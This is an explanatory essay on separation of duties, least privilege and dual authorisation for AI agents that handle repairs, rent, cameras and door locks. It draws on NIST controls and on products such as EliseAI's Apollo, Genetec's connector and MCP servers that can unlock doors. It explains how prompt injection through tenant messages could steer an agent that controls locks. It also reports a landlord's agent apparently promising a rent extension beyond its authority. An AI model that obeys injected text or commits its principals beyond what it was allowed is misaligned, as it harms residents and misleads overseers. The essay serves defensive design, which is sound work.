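# Separation of duties for AI agents with access to physical security systems

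## Separation of duties, and what an AI agent in a building can do

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and conceal it. For example, a company may require two signatures on a cheque. In a building, one person might take tenants' complaints, another send out the plumber and a third hold the keys. Property companies now give some of these jobs to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through software tools as well as write text. Agents already answer complaints, order repairs and watch cameras, and some companies are connecting them to door systems. Each connection gives the agent a permission, and somebody has to decide which permissions one agent may hold together and which need a second party.

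McKinsey's March 2026 article *How agentic AI can reshape real estate’s operating model* begins with a leaking pipe. At 6:12 a.m., water starts to drip into the ceiling of a 12th-floor apartment. Normally, nobody acts until the property manager comes in at 9 a.m. and has to find out, among other things, whether staff can reach the shutoff valve in the apartment above. An AI agent monitoring a sensor instead identifies the 13th-floor apartment where the leak began, alerts a maintenance worker and lets the worker in through a smart lock while the residents are out. The worker can shut off the water within minutes. The agent also finds vendors for the repair and drafts a notice telling the residents when to expect them.

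McKinsey introduces this version with the word "imagine". It is a consultancy's illustration, not a documented deployment, so it is not evidence of how well such a system works. McKinsey does say that organisations it helped to automate maintenance saved more than 30 percent of the time on many workflows. The commercial incentive is strong, as AI agents could do work that takes up 41 percent of working hours in US construction and real estate, according to *The agentic real estate workforce*, a McKinsey chart that accompanies the article.

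The story contains seven duties.

| Duty | Who has it in the leaking-pipe scenario |
|---|---|
| Taking the report | The agent, through the sensor |
| Judging it | The agent, which traces the water to the 13th floor |
| Ordering the work | The agent, which alerts the worker and contacts vendors |
| Granting entry | The agent, through the smart lock |
| Watching the visit | Nobody |
| Recording | Presumably the agent, which starts the work orders |
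| Reviewing | The property manager, some hours later |

A human worker still turns the valve and would notice if the floor were dry. But by then the worker is already inside the home of people who are out. The same agent sent the worker the message and unlocked the door, and nobody else in the scenario approves the entry.

In the same article, McKinsey calls for role-based permissions, human approval where required, audit trails and a clear line between giving advice and taking action. It also recommends "stop points" at which the agent waits for a person. Its examples all concern money (a large vendor invoice, a concession on a lease renewal and a bigger allowance for tenant improvements). Nobody can undo an entry into a bedroom the way an owner can dispute an invoice the following week.

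### The standard definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. The controls that matter most for the leaking pipe apply to an AI agent with little reinterpretation, although they do not mention AI.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to write down which duties need separating and then set the access permissions in its systems to match. The second requirement is more demanding, because a rule in a staff handbook or in the agent's written instructions does not meet it if the agent's account can still open the door. NIST adds that the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. It also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. In the leaking pipe example, the ticketing software, the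 lock software and the vendor list might each have sensible permissions, but an agent with an account on all three could still run the whole job.

Least privilege, control AC-6, means giving a party only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. NIST applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes AI agents. For the leak, the agent needs permission to open one apartment, for one worker, for perhaps an hour. Standing permission to open every apartment in the building is over-privilege, even if the agent never misuses it. A related control in the catalogue makes temporary accounts expire automatically after a set period, so an administrator doesn't have to remember to close them.

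Dual authorisation is often confused with separation of duties. Separation of duties gives different steps of a job to different parties, while dual authorisation, control AC-3(2), requires two parties for the same step. The system executes a command only after two authorised individuals have approved it. NIST also calls this two-person control, and nuclear sites apply a strict form of it as the two-person rule. In the apartment building, separation of duties would let the agent order the repair while somebody else grants entry, and dual authorisation would require two people to approve the unlock command.

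For AC-3(2), NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who approve, to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A delayed response to a burst pipe at dawn is a mild example of that risk. An organisation can prepare for emergencies without giving the agent standing power over the doors, which is the usual proposal. It can instead use a control in NIST's catalogue called audited override, in which the organisation defines in advance the conditions under which a named role may bypass the normal check, and the system records each use.

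That record belongs in the audit log, which shows who did what and when and is kept for later review. AC-6(9) requires organisations to log every use of a privileged function because, NIST explains, both authorised users and outsiders who have taken over an account can misuse these functions. Logging is one of the few ways to catch an insider, meaning an authorised user who does harm with legitimately given access, because the system is meant to open every door that person uses. This works only if the insider cannot edit the log, which is why AC-5 keeps the two kinds of administrator separate.

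AC-3(2) requires dual authorisation for "organization-defined" commands and actions, and AC-5 requires separation of "organization-defined" duties. Both leave the definitions to the organisation, so a landlord who follows NIST's catalogue still has to decide whether either requirement applies to opening an occupied apartment.

### From two keys to purchase orders

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege and a computing version of separation of duties that it called separation of privilege. It credits Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a mechanism that needs two keys is sturdier than one that needs a single key. Once the lock is shut, different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust"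 is enough to open it.

An AI agent that controls a building's doors could wrongly open one because it misread a sensor, because someone deceived it, or because it turned against its owner. An argument that considers only the last of these leaves out most of the case for requiring a second approval.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an error and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the harm. They had less confidence in relying on records alone. A tamperproof log may help an owner discover unauthorised use, but a clever attacker can often undo the traces, and discovery comes after the loss. They also warned against treating their design principles as absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review, but may turn out to be acceptable.

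David Clark and David Wilson extended the idea from locks to business processes in 1987. Military security had mostly concerned secrets, but firms worried more about fraud and error. As Simon and Zurko (1997) recount in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Clark and Wilson's policy has a firm break a process into steps and assign each to a different person, so that its records keep matching the real things they describe. In a building, an entry reading "leak repaired" is more likely to be true if it is written by someone other than the plumber being paid for the repair. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for some operations at random, so that two people plotting together would succeed only by luck. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Their paper drew enough attention that several computing and security bodies sponsored a workshop in response in October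 1987, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

The standard example is the purchase order. A clerk who can both create and approve orders can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If the firm splits the two steps between two people, the fraud requires a conspiracy. Simon and Zurko emphasize that involving a second person raises the risk of exposure, which discourages the attempt.

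In the leaking-pipe article, McKinsey expects early systems to include manual approval steps and says that teams may automate a step once they are confident in it, for example where people click the approve button "the vast majority of the time". That is reasonable if the step is only there to catch honest mistakes, but not if it is also meant to deter people from submitting bad requests. If deterrence works, few requests will be bad, and the approver will approve nearly all of them. An approver who has stopped reading the requests will do the same, so a high approval rate is a poor reason to remove the step.

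### Static and dynamic separation

Software usually enforces separation of duties through roles. A role is a named set of permissions that matches a job, such as "raises repair orders" or "approves repair orders".

Under static separation, one party may never hold two conflicting roles. If an agent can raise repair orders, the administrator cannot give it the approving role, for any apartment, on any day. Ferraiolo (2001), in a proposed US standard for role-based access control, writes such a rule as a pair, (role set, n), with n at least 2. No user may hold n or more of the roles in the set. If the set is {raise order, approve order, grant entry} and n = 2, a user may hold only one of the three roles. With n = 3, a user may hold up to two, so an agent could still order a repair and grant entry for it.

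Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. Two building managers who cover for each other, for example, may each need to raise and approve repair orders. Dynamic separation lets each of them hold both roles but not use both on the same job. If the first manager raises the repair order for the 13th floor, only the second can approve it.

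Researchers also use "dynamic" for other rules. In Ferraiolo's definition, a user may not have both roles active in the same session, which is roughly the time between logging in and logging out. On its own, that rule would let a manager raise an order, log out, log in again in the other role and approve it. An agent could do the same in seconds as an ordinary part of its work. The same-job rule prevents this. In the version that Simon and Zurko call object-based, nobody may act on an object they have already acted on.

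Their own, more flexible version relies on a history of actions, which is conceptually a three-dimensional table of parties, actions and targets. H(p, a, t) is 1 if party p has performed action a on target t, and 0 if not. For a repair job t that consists of raising, approving and admitting, the system refuses any request that would give one party a 1 for all three actions. The same party may do two of them on this job, or all three across different jobs. An organisation can also require an order of events, so that approval counts only if it comes after a properly completed request.

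The main argument for dynamic separation among people is that staff are scarce and jobs overlap. This argument is weaker for AI agents, since a company can cheaply set up a second agent account. Static separation is also easier to check, because an auditor needs only the list of permissions. The same-job rule needs software that links the repair ticket in one system to the unlocking in another as parts of one job. If different firms supply the two systems, somebody has to build that link.

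### What door and camera software lets an operator do

"Access to the doors" can mean several powers, some much greater than others. An access control system is the software and hardware that control who may open which door and when. Its operator can typically unlock a door once from a distance, which is what the leaking pipe requires. The operator can also issue a card, code or phone key, assign people to groups with set doors and hours, cancel a credential, hold a door open or lock an area down. The system reports doors that someone has forced or left open, and it records entries and refusals. An administrator can also create other operators.

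Unlocking a door gives access only until the door closes, but a new credential lasts until someone cancels it, and an agent that can create operators can produce any number of credentials. An agent with no permission to open doors can still open every door in the building if it can edit the access groups. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with computer files. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must check whether O'Hara is on the list of permitted readers, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

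A video management system does for cameras what an access control system does for doors. An operator may watch live pictures, replay and search recordings, steer a camera that moves, export a clip, set how long the system keeps footage, or delete it. Exporting footage of who comes home with whom is a much greater power than watching a lobby. Control over deletion and retention also matters because the footage and the door log are separate records of the same event. Separation of duties exists to prevent one party from being able to unlock a door, alter the log and remove the footage, since that party could both do something wrong and hide it.

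NIST lists the physical functions separately: authorising people to enter, controlling the entrance, monitoring physical access (including by video surveillance) and keeping visitor records. It contrasts these with "logical" controls, which operate inside a computer system. The two kinds overlap in a smart lock, because once an agent can open a door by sending a command, the rules on who may send commands also determine who may enter.

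### How an agent differs from a clerk

A human clerk in a management office could, in principle, have every power in the table above. What changes when an agent has them?

An AI agent differs from a human clerk in how it processes text. A clerk who reads a tenant's email knows that it is from a tenant. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models blur the distinction between data and instructions, because text drives their reasoning and planning. A message, a vendor's reply or a web page can therefore steer what the agent does next. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants text that the agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. NIST had already warned that if software runs with higher privileges than the people who use it, those people may indirectly gain its privileges. A tenant with no power over the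 neighbours' locks comes closer to having it by writing to an agent that controls them.

Instructions to the agent are a weak defence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary security mechanisms, which behave the same way every time, with a model trained never to do a certain thing. Such a model obeys only with some probability. A safeguard that correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorised requests still lets one percent through, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed. The paper recommends enforcing limits outside the model, which in a building means in the lock software rather than in the prompt.

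Speed also matters, partly because the slower manual process served as an informal control. McKinsey describes the automated chain as replacing "a dozen phone calls". Nobody designed those calls as safeguards, but each one reached a person who could ask why a stranger needed access to the 13th floor. An agent that runs the chain in minutes can also repeat a mistake in many apartments before the property manager starts work at nine.

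The breadth of an agent's permissions is probably the most practical difference. Zhang and colleagues' general case is an agent that can read a user's financial and contact details, send emails, make payments and change the calendar, and that has all these powers from the start, whichever one the task needs. They say that overly broad access to data raises the risk of leaks. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such broad permissions are hard to avoid. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but whoever installs an agent has to set its permissions before knowing what tasks it will be given. An agent asked to comment on one item in a software project should be able to open that item and write in its comment box, and do nothing else, but the next request may need different permissions. It is easiest to grant everything the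 agent might ever use. Christodorescu and colleagues find a violation of least privilege in at least four of the eleven real attacks on agents that they examine.

Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the agent in two. A persistent part keeps the user's profile and has no contact with outsiders, while a temporary part receives only the data needed for one task, communicates with outsiders and is then discarded. In their tests, this kept the agent useful and substantially reduced the privacy risks. McKinsey also prefers many small agents with clear boundaries to one that "does maintenance". Both designs apply least privilege well, but they don't separate duties if all the parts log in to the door system under the same account, because the system has no way to distinguish them.

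Copying makes that problem worse. A company can run ten copies of one agent and give each its own account, so that one copy raises the repair order and another approves it. The software would treat these two copies as separate principals, meaning people or agents to which it grants permissions and attributes actions. Simon and Zurko had already insisted that organisations separate duties between users and not merely between principals, because one person may have several accounts. Ferraiolo limited "user" to human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". In 2001 there was little need to decide whether two copies of a model count as two users. Two such copies share the same training and often the same instructions, so a message that deceives one has a fair chance of deceiving the other. A second copy might still catch an error if it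 sees different evidence, such as a camera image instead of the tenant's email, but it is a weaker check than a second person with separate knowledge and something to lose.

If all the copies instead share one broad credential, the record is also less complete. The door log would show that the building's agent opened the 13th-floor apartment at 6:14, but not which copy sent the command or whose message prompted it. NIST warns of "the lack of accountability" with shared accounts.

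## Apartment agents that take complaints and order repairs

EliseAI, a New York company founded in 2017, sells landlords AI agents that answer prospective tenants, take repair requests and chase late rent. It covers more than 10 percent of the US apartment market, according to *Investing in EliseAI* by a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in the company. Its rivals are building similar products. Entrata, which makes property management software used for about 2.5 million homes, has announced more than 100 built-in agents, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

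Early apartment agents seemed to have narrow roles. According to a 2024 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, property manager Jason Busboom used three bots at a complex of 814 apartments and town homes. Matt took repair requests and managed appointments, Lisa answered prospective tenants, and Hunter reminded people to pay the rent. This division of work would count as separation of duties only if each bot had its own account and limits in the landlord's software.

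EliseAI launched Apollo on 3 September 2026. Commercial Observer's *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* describes it as a single agent that can perform any task on the company's platform, from answering leasing questions to assigning and completing work orders for repairs. Apollo is for staff rather than tenants. A leasing agent can tell it to message everyone who toured the building yesterday, and it sends the messages. EliseAI says it ran Apollo through thousands of tests, including maintenance emergencies, but gives no failure rate.

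### What Apollo inherits from its user

Apollo "inherits the user's permissions exactly", according to EliseAI. This rule is useful because it preserves any existing separation of duties between two employees. If a landlord has barred a clerk from approving repair orders, the clerk cannot get around the ban by asking Apollo to do it.

However, the rule limits Apollo to what the user may do, while least privilege would limit it to what the task needs. A regional manager who asks Apollo to reword one message gives it authority over every building the manager runs. If one employee already has two duties that should be separate, Apollo has both and can perform them much faster. Many managers probably have permissions they have never used because the menus are tedious, and EliseAI advertises Apollo partly as a way to make "large-scale system changes" with a typed request.

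EliseAI also says that Apollo can reach all of the platform's settings. The agents that talk to tenants follow these settings, for example when deciding what counts as an emergency, so an employee with permission to edit them can use Apollo to change how those agents treat every tenant. Saltzer and Schroeder found the same problem with file permissions.

The company promises that Apollo acts "with you in control". Neither its page on Apollo nor Commercial Observer says that anyone must confirm an action before Apollo takes it. They also don't say whether the platform's records distinguish what Apollo did from what the user did by hand.

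### A repair request, step by step

Tenants use a different product, called ResidentAI. According to EliseAI, they text or call a single number, in any of more than 50 languages, and the agent asks for photos or video if it needs them. The agent then judges the request using rules the landlord has set in advance for which problems are emergencies and which ones tenants should first try to fix themselves. If a tenant's lights are out, for example, EliseAI says the agent explains how to reset the safety outlet and then how to check the breaker box.

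The company uses similar methods on emergency maintenance calls, and says that its products de-escalate more than 20 percent of requests. This may be the most consequential thing the agent does alone. Each successful case saves a technician a trip, but the figure includes every request the agent de-escalated, whether or not it was right to. If the agent wrongly persuades a tenant that a problem can wait, no technician comes, and staff may learn of the mistake only when the tenant calls again. Requiring a second approval for repair orders would not catch this mistake, because the agent would not have placed an order.

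When the job does need a worker, the agent files a work order. According to EliseAI, its Maintenance App then picks a technician by location, skills and availability, and managers can override the choice. This is a weaker check than requiring approval, because the assignment stands even if no manager has looked at it, but that seems fine for a minor repair such as a dripping tap.

EliseAI's *VoiceAI Emergency Escalation Behavior*, a support document, describes two ways the agent hands emergencies to people. It can connect the tenant's call to a member of the emergency maintenance team. Or it can tell the tenant to expect a text or call soon, hang up and start phoning the team itself, after which a team member contacts the tenant. Employees can also have the AI phone the on-call team by creating an emergency work order, according to EliseAI's *VoiceAI Escalation Behavior for Emergency Maintenance*.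 The box for this is already ticked, and the employee can untick it. If the employee has already assigned a technician or vendor, the AI leaves the job to that person and does not phone the team.

The next step is getting into the apartment. *Busboom Group boosts resident retention and streamlines maintenance with EliseAI*, a summary of one of the company's case studies, mentions that the agent "asked for maintenance permissions". This presumably means asking tenants whether a worker may come in while they are out. An agent that can only record a tenant's consent has much less power than one that can open the door, but a worker with a key may treat the record as sufficient permission to enter.

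Neither EliseAI's page on Apollo nor Commercial Observer's report specifies whether the agent can issue entry codes. The clearest hint in the company's other material is that when tenants are locked out of their homes, ResidentAI phones someone according to a call-routing plan set up by the landlord.

That could change without any change to Apollo. The agent can do whatever its user can do on the platform, so its power over doors depends on what landlords connect to it. In a June 2025 release about AI-guided apartment tours, EliseAI invited other vendors to propose integrations. If a landlord connected a lock system and let leasing staff issue codes through the platform, Apollo could, by the company's description, issue them too, without anyone having to decide separately that an AI agent should have that power.

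After the technician's visit, somebody has to close the work order. Commercial Observer lists "completing" work orders among Apollo's tasks, which presumably means marking them as done, since a technician still has to fix the pipe. Apollo, rather than the technician, then records the repair, which is the separation Clark and Wilson wanted. But Apollo has not seen the pipe, so unless it gets a photo or asks the tenant, its entry only repeats what the technician reported.

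### The case for speed

Landlords have good reasons to want all this to happen quickly. Before Busboom started using AI agents, a staff of eight looked after the 814 homes and worked more overtime than they wanted. According to the case study, the agent now answers tenants within one to two minutes, around the clock. Water damage, as in the leaking-pipe scenario, gets worse by the minute, and a tenant who reports a leak at 2 a.m. is better off with an agent that answers than with an office voicemail.

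According to EliseAI's support document, its AI currently prioritises escalating an emergency over verifying the resident's identity. If the AI does not recognise the caller, it still starts phoning the emergency team but does not create a work order.

This rule seems sensible. A visitor may be the first to see water coming through a ceiling, and a false alarm does little more than wake an on-call worker. The worker can ask questions before setting out, and the call doesn't open any doors. The agent saves time by reaching a human sooner, but a human still handles the problem. The same rule would be dangerous if the agent could also issue entry codes, because a caller could then get in just by claiming there was an emergency.

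So the argument for speed is strong for raising the alarm and weaker for entry, where a person can often answer within minutes. It is weaker still for decisions about money that have no deadline that day, which landlords' agents also make. EliseAI's *AI for Centralized Property Management* advertises an agent that arranges and manages payment plans and answers questions about rent during conversations about repairs. A case in North Carolina shows what can go wrong when an agent handles both rent and repairs.

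### The Raleigh eviction

In December 2025, Colony Townhome Apartments, a complex in Raleigh, told residents that a new AI agent called Olivia could handle their questions about rent and maintenance, as Frank Landymore recounts in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal and Evicts Her* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from WRAL, a local broadcaster that examined the emails and interviewed the tenant, Laura Mack. Landymore does not name the company that supplies Olivia, so EliseAI's documents are not evidence of how Colony set Olivia up.

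Miraflor (2026) reports in *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* that Mack received an email on 8 November 2026, signed "Colony Townhome Apartments", asking when she wanted to pay the $3,934.17 she owed. She answered that she could pay at the end of the month. The reply read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works."

Sarnowski (2026) reports in *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted because an AI assistant approved her late rent?* that Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November and had to leave on 19 November, 11 days before the date in the email. According to Mack, a leasing agent then explained that Olivia had written the emails and had granted the extension by mistake.

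Olivia's messages are supposed to be labeled as coming from an AI, but the ones Mack received were not. They included an apology for the hole in her downstairs bathroom ceiling. "I thought it was someone from the office," Mack told WRAL, because the email had all her information and mentioned the bathroom. An agent that handled only rent would have had no reason to know about the ceiling. The broad access to data that worried Zhang and colleagues caused no leak here, but it made a mistaken message more convincing.

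The landlord has confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. On 20 November its spokesperson, Alfred Leach, said that the owners were still gathering information. DRMahfouz (2026), in *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay...*, notes that the company had not publicly confirmed whether Olivia was behind the messages, whether it had authority to approve extensions, or whether staff read the exchange before going ahead with the eviction. The pseudonymous newsletter also relies on WRAL, and it leaves out Leach's fuller reply of 24 November. Miraflor quotes that reply, in which Leach argued that Mack already knew about the pending eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout."

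DRMahfouz also considers it unclear whether eviction proceedings had begun when Mack got the email. The City of Raleigh's guidance, *Evictions and Foreclosures*, makes it likely that they were nearly over. According to the guidance, a magistrate's decision becomes final if neither side appeals within ten calendar days. The sheriff then sends the tenant a letter with a date to leave, and locks out anyone who stays past it. If Mack's case followed that order, the magistrate must have ruled against her by 9 November for a lockout on the 19th. If the notice of 16 November was the sheriff's letter, the ruling came by the 6th, at least two days before the email asked her to choose a payment date.

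Mack went to the Wake County courthouse on 19 November to challenge the eviction, but this did not stop it, and two days later she was living in a hotel. She does not dispute that she owed the rent. Her case was still open on 2 December, when *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her as "fighting eviction".

### Permission to converse and permission to commit

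A landlord may want an agent to talk to tenants about rent without letting it commit the landlord to a change in the amount or due date. Offices commonly separate these permissions for people, so that a receptionist can take a message about late rent but only the manager can agree to wait for it.

The line between talking to tenants and making commitments to them is harder to enforce with an agent. Lock software can refuse a command to open a door, whoever sends it, but an agent that may write to tenants can write a promise. If a landlord blocks an agent from creating payment plans in the accounting software, the agent could still tell a tenant by email that paying on 30 November is fine. The landlord can instruct it not to, but it may not always obey. In practice, an agent allowed to converse with tenants can make some commitments unless software or a person checks its messages before they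 go out.

Companies had some warning of this in 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Futurism cited the case that year in an article about landlords' bots and asked what would happen if a bot made a promise its owners could not keep. The Canadian ruling does not bind a court in North Carolina, but it suggests that a company that lets software write on its behalf cannot count on disowning what the software writes.

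Treating only one side's promises as real is also somewhat unfair. EliseAI's *Getting Started with DelinquencyAI* describes how the company's rent-collection product sends notes on conversations with tenants to the landlord's property management software, if the landlord uses Entrata or RealPage. In a sample note, a tenant wanted to talk to her fiancé before giving "a promise to pay date". Landlords buy such a product largely because tenants' promises to it are worth something. Mack made such a promise, and the reply accepted it.

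Labelling the messages would have helped a little. In 2024, Bisnow's *AI Is Coming For Delinquent Renters* reported that EliseAI's rent-collection bot introduced itself with a human name and disclosed that it was a virtual assistant only if a tenant asked. Jim Burgin, a North Carolina state senator, has spent three years trying to pass a "Bot Bill" that would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. A label might have prompted Mack to call the office and check. But she still would not have known from it whether Olivia could grant an extension, and Colony had already announced that Olivia handled questions about rent. Burgin seems right to treat notification and liability as separate matters.

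A separate approval step would probably have prevented the false reassurance, though not the eviction, because the debt and the court order would have been the same. The email of 8 November arrived on a Sunday, so Mack might have waited an extra day for an employee to approve the reply, but the payment was still three weeks away. She could have learned that the lockout was going ahead and had about ten days to prepare instead of three. She might also have had time to appeal, if the magistrate had ruled within the previous ten days.

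This assumes that the approver knew about the court case. An employee who saw only the balance and the draft reply would see a tenant offering to pay in full, and would very likely approve the reply. The sentence was literally true, since the landlord would presumably have accepted $3,934 on 30 November, but it was misleading because it left out that Mack would no longer live there. An approver who looks only for errors in the text would miss that. The second check is worth the delay only if the approver has information that the agent lacks. If the landlord's software had a record of the lockout, it could also have kept Mack off the list for rent emails, which would have delayed nobody's reply.

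Requiring approval for every message would defeat the purpose of the agent and hurt some tenants. EliseAI says its agent can arrange a payment plan for tenants who need more time, and a tenant who is short of money may be glad to do that at midnight without explaining it to a manager. Landlords can keep most of this benefit if they set the terms in advance and send staff only the exceptions, such as a tenant with a lockout pending.

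Burgin would put the check later. "Before someone evicted that lady, they should have reviewed their documents," the senator told WRAL. An employee who read the emails on 16 November would have found a written acceptance of a later date and could have asked the owners to honour it. Leach said a payment arrangement would not change the lockout, but a landlord can presumably ask to postpone an eviction it sought. A review at that point would not have delayed replies to tenants, and it would have come before the eviction, which was the hardest step to undo.

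## AI agents connected to cameras and door systems in shops and offices

EliseAI's Apollo could open apartment doors only if a landlord connected a lock system to it. Companies that make door and camera systems, mostly for offices, shops and warehouses, are now building their own connections for AI agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Physical Security* (2026) describes how agents increasingly operate security platforms through the interfaces that suppliers publish for other software. Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. It covers what an agent may do in some detail but includes much less about how often the agent makes mistakes.

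### Watching cameras and judging alarms

Ambient.ai, a California company, sells AI agents that watch security cameras. In Security Business' *The Machine That Watches Everything* (2026), its chief executive, Shikhar Shrestha, says from experience that people watch almost none of the cameras at sites with more than 50. If that is typical, the agents mostly do work that nobody was doing before, which is a good reason to buy them.

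The company announcement *Ambient.ai introduces new agentic physical security capabilities for monitoring and investigations* describes an agent that scans every connected camera around the clock. Every 60 seconds, it shows the operator the single most relevant event, with a written description. That is 1,440 events a day, regardless of the number of cameras. The agent can't open doors, but its selections largely determine what the operator looks at.

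Operators can also search recordings by describing a person in ordinary words, then follow that person from camera to camera. The software writes an account of the incident, which the operator can edit. This is useful after a theft, but it also makes it easy to find out where a colleague went all day, which used to take hours of watching recordings. Employees have misused cameras even without such help. Ambient.ai says that operators can share a case through an expiring link and that the system keeps a full audit trail of the sharing. Its announcement doesn't mention a log of searches, so an operator who looked up a colleague and shared nothing might never appear in that trail. A search by clothing would probably also fall outside the EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain face matches.

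Ambient.ai's agents also judge alarms from door systems. *Ambient.ai Expands Ambient Access Intelligence with New Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that in May the company added functions that find doors with chronic faults and show which doors are physically unsecured. Security Business reports that one customer's system automatically cleared 94 percent of 240,000 alarms, which would leave about 14,400 for people. Ambient.ai wants software to do 80 percent of security operations and expects this to happen within two to three years, with people doing the rest.

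The 94 percent figure measures how much work the customer avoided and doesn't show how many of the cleared alarms were real. If the agent were wrong once in every thousand clearances, it would have dismissed about 226 real alarms. Guards facing 240,000 alarms would miss some too, perhaps more. But the agent's mistakes are hard to notice because, as with the repair requests EliseAI wrongly de-escalated, nothing happens afterwards. Making a person approve every clearance would bring back most of the work, but a supervisor could check a sample while the footage still exists.

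Some suppliers describe their agents' powers only vaguely. Salesforce, which uses a video-analysis agent at its own office tower, writes in *The New Frontier of Physical AI* that its agents can "perceive, reason, and take action" in physical spaces. Taking action could mean messaging a guard or opening a door, and a buyer has to look at the commands the agent can send to find out which.

### How an outside agent reaches a door

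The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between AI applications and other software. It lets a security manager connect an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to a door system without paying a developer.

The door system's supplier, or another company, runs an MCP server, a program that offers the assistant a list of tools. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as a function that an AI application can use "to perform an action in the real world". One tool might list a building's doors and another might unlock a door. When the manager types a request to let in a courier, the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as which door. The server sends the command to the door system through an account, then returns the result to the model as text.

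The owner can limit the agent in two places outside the model, as Christodorescu and colleagues recommend. The server can leave a dangerous tool off the agent's list, and the door system can refuse any command that the agent's account lacks permission to send. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to home-automation software, describes sets of tools, some of which work only for administrators.

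MCP servers for security systems differ greatly in what they allow:

- Avigilon, which makes cameras and door systems, has a server that only answers questions about technical documentation. It can't run reports, add users or change settings, according to Avigilon's *Alta Protect MCP connection*.
- A package for Spot AI cameras can count people and vehicles, report licence plates and open live views from up to four cameras at once. PyPI's *spot ai mcp*, its page in a public library of Python software, also lists a general tool that can read any documented part of the camera company's interface. An agent with this package changes nothing, but it can see a lot.
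- The door-system supplier Brivo (2026), which counts more than 25 million users, released a server in October for the firms that install its systems. Their assistants can use it to analyse customer accounts and monitor equipment, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026).
- Vinkius, a separate company that sells MCP servers for other firms' products, offers one that can open Brivo doors. Most of the ten tools in Vinkius' *Brivo MCP Server for OpenAI Agents SDK* look up things such as users, credentials, schedules and recent entries, but one momentarily unlocks a door.

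According to Vinkius, a customer sets up this last server by entering a Brivo key, username and password. The agent can then presumably do whatever that login permits, within the limits of the ten tools. Apollo inherits its user's permissions in a similar way, but here the door system may not detect that an agent is involved. If the agent uses the facilities manager's login to open a door at 3 a.m., the log may well show that the manager opened it, and the manager would have to prove otherwise. A separate login for the agent, restricted to the doors it needs, would fix much of this.

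Vinkius offered a tool that lets an AI agent unlock the doors of Brivo's customers. A customer can turn it on with its own Brivo key and login, so Brivo didn't have to decide that agents should be able to do this.

### What Genetec promises about approval

Genetec, a Montreal company, describes its controls more fully. Its Security Center software combines video, door access, intrusion alarms and intercoms. On 18 November 2026, the company launched an MCP connector for outside assistants. Begeek published the press release as *Genetec lance le connecteur MCP de Security Center pour accélérer les opérations* (2026).

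According to Genetec, administrators set the connector's permissions and choose whether an assistant can only view information or also take actions. The assistant gets a fixed set of tools for particular jobs, not unlimited access to the underlying system. Users must approve sensitive actions before the software carries them out. These limits are sensible. The choice between viewing and acting is especially useful because an administrator can start by allowing only viewing.

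The release, however, doesn't define a sensitive action or require approval from someone other than the person who made the request. Employees who approve their own requests may catch the assistant's misunderstandings, but this step won't stop a dishonest employee. NIST's dual authorisation would require a second person, which Genetec doesn't promise.

The connector's first tools are for setting up equipment, and the release doesn't mention unlocking doors. In Genetec's example, an administrator gives the assistant a floor plan and asks it to create a new area with all the doors on the plan, without changing existing settings. The assistant does this in minutes instead of hours. It can also apply a settings template to hundreds of devices.

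A wrong door setting, like a wrongly issued credential, stays in place until somebody notices it, and a mistake in one template could affect hundreds of devices. The approver would have to check hundreds of changes to catch the mistake, and few people will do that carefully for a tool they bought to save time.

Genetec doesn't mention logs of what the assistant does. It says the connector gives no direct access to database operations that would let an agent create, change or delete system data by itself. If that data includes the door log, the agent presumably can't erase its own entries through the connector. This matters more in a combined platform, where one system holds both the door log and the camera footage.

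### Agents that write the rules for doors

An agent can also affect who gets in by writing software. In May 2026, Brivo announced documentation and tools that help AI agents build programs to connect its doors and cameras with other systems. Collin Trimble, who runs a security installation company in Houston, used an agent called OpenClaw to connect Brivo's door system to another company's intrusion detector. Trimble says he only had to describe the result he wanted in ordinary language.

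The announcement lists several new connections but does not specify which ones an agent wrote. A gym franchise grants or revokes access based on whether members have paid. A rental company texts temporary digital keys to people who want to tour a property alone. Some warehouses and apartment buildings open their gates when a camera recognises a licence plate.

An agent that writes a gym's door program might never have permission to open a door itself, but the program does, and it still controls who gets in after the agent has finished. If the agent misunderstands what counts as paid, the program will lock out paying members every morning until someone fixes the code. A second party would be most useful before the program starts running, when it could test awkward cases, such as a member whose bank card has just expired.

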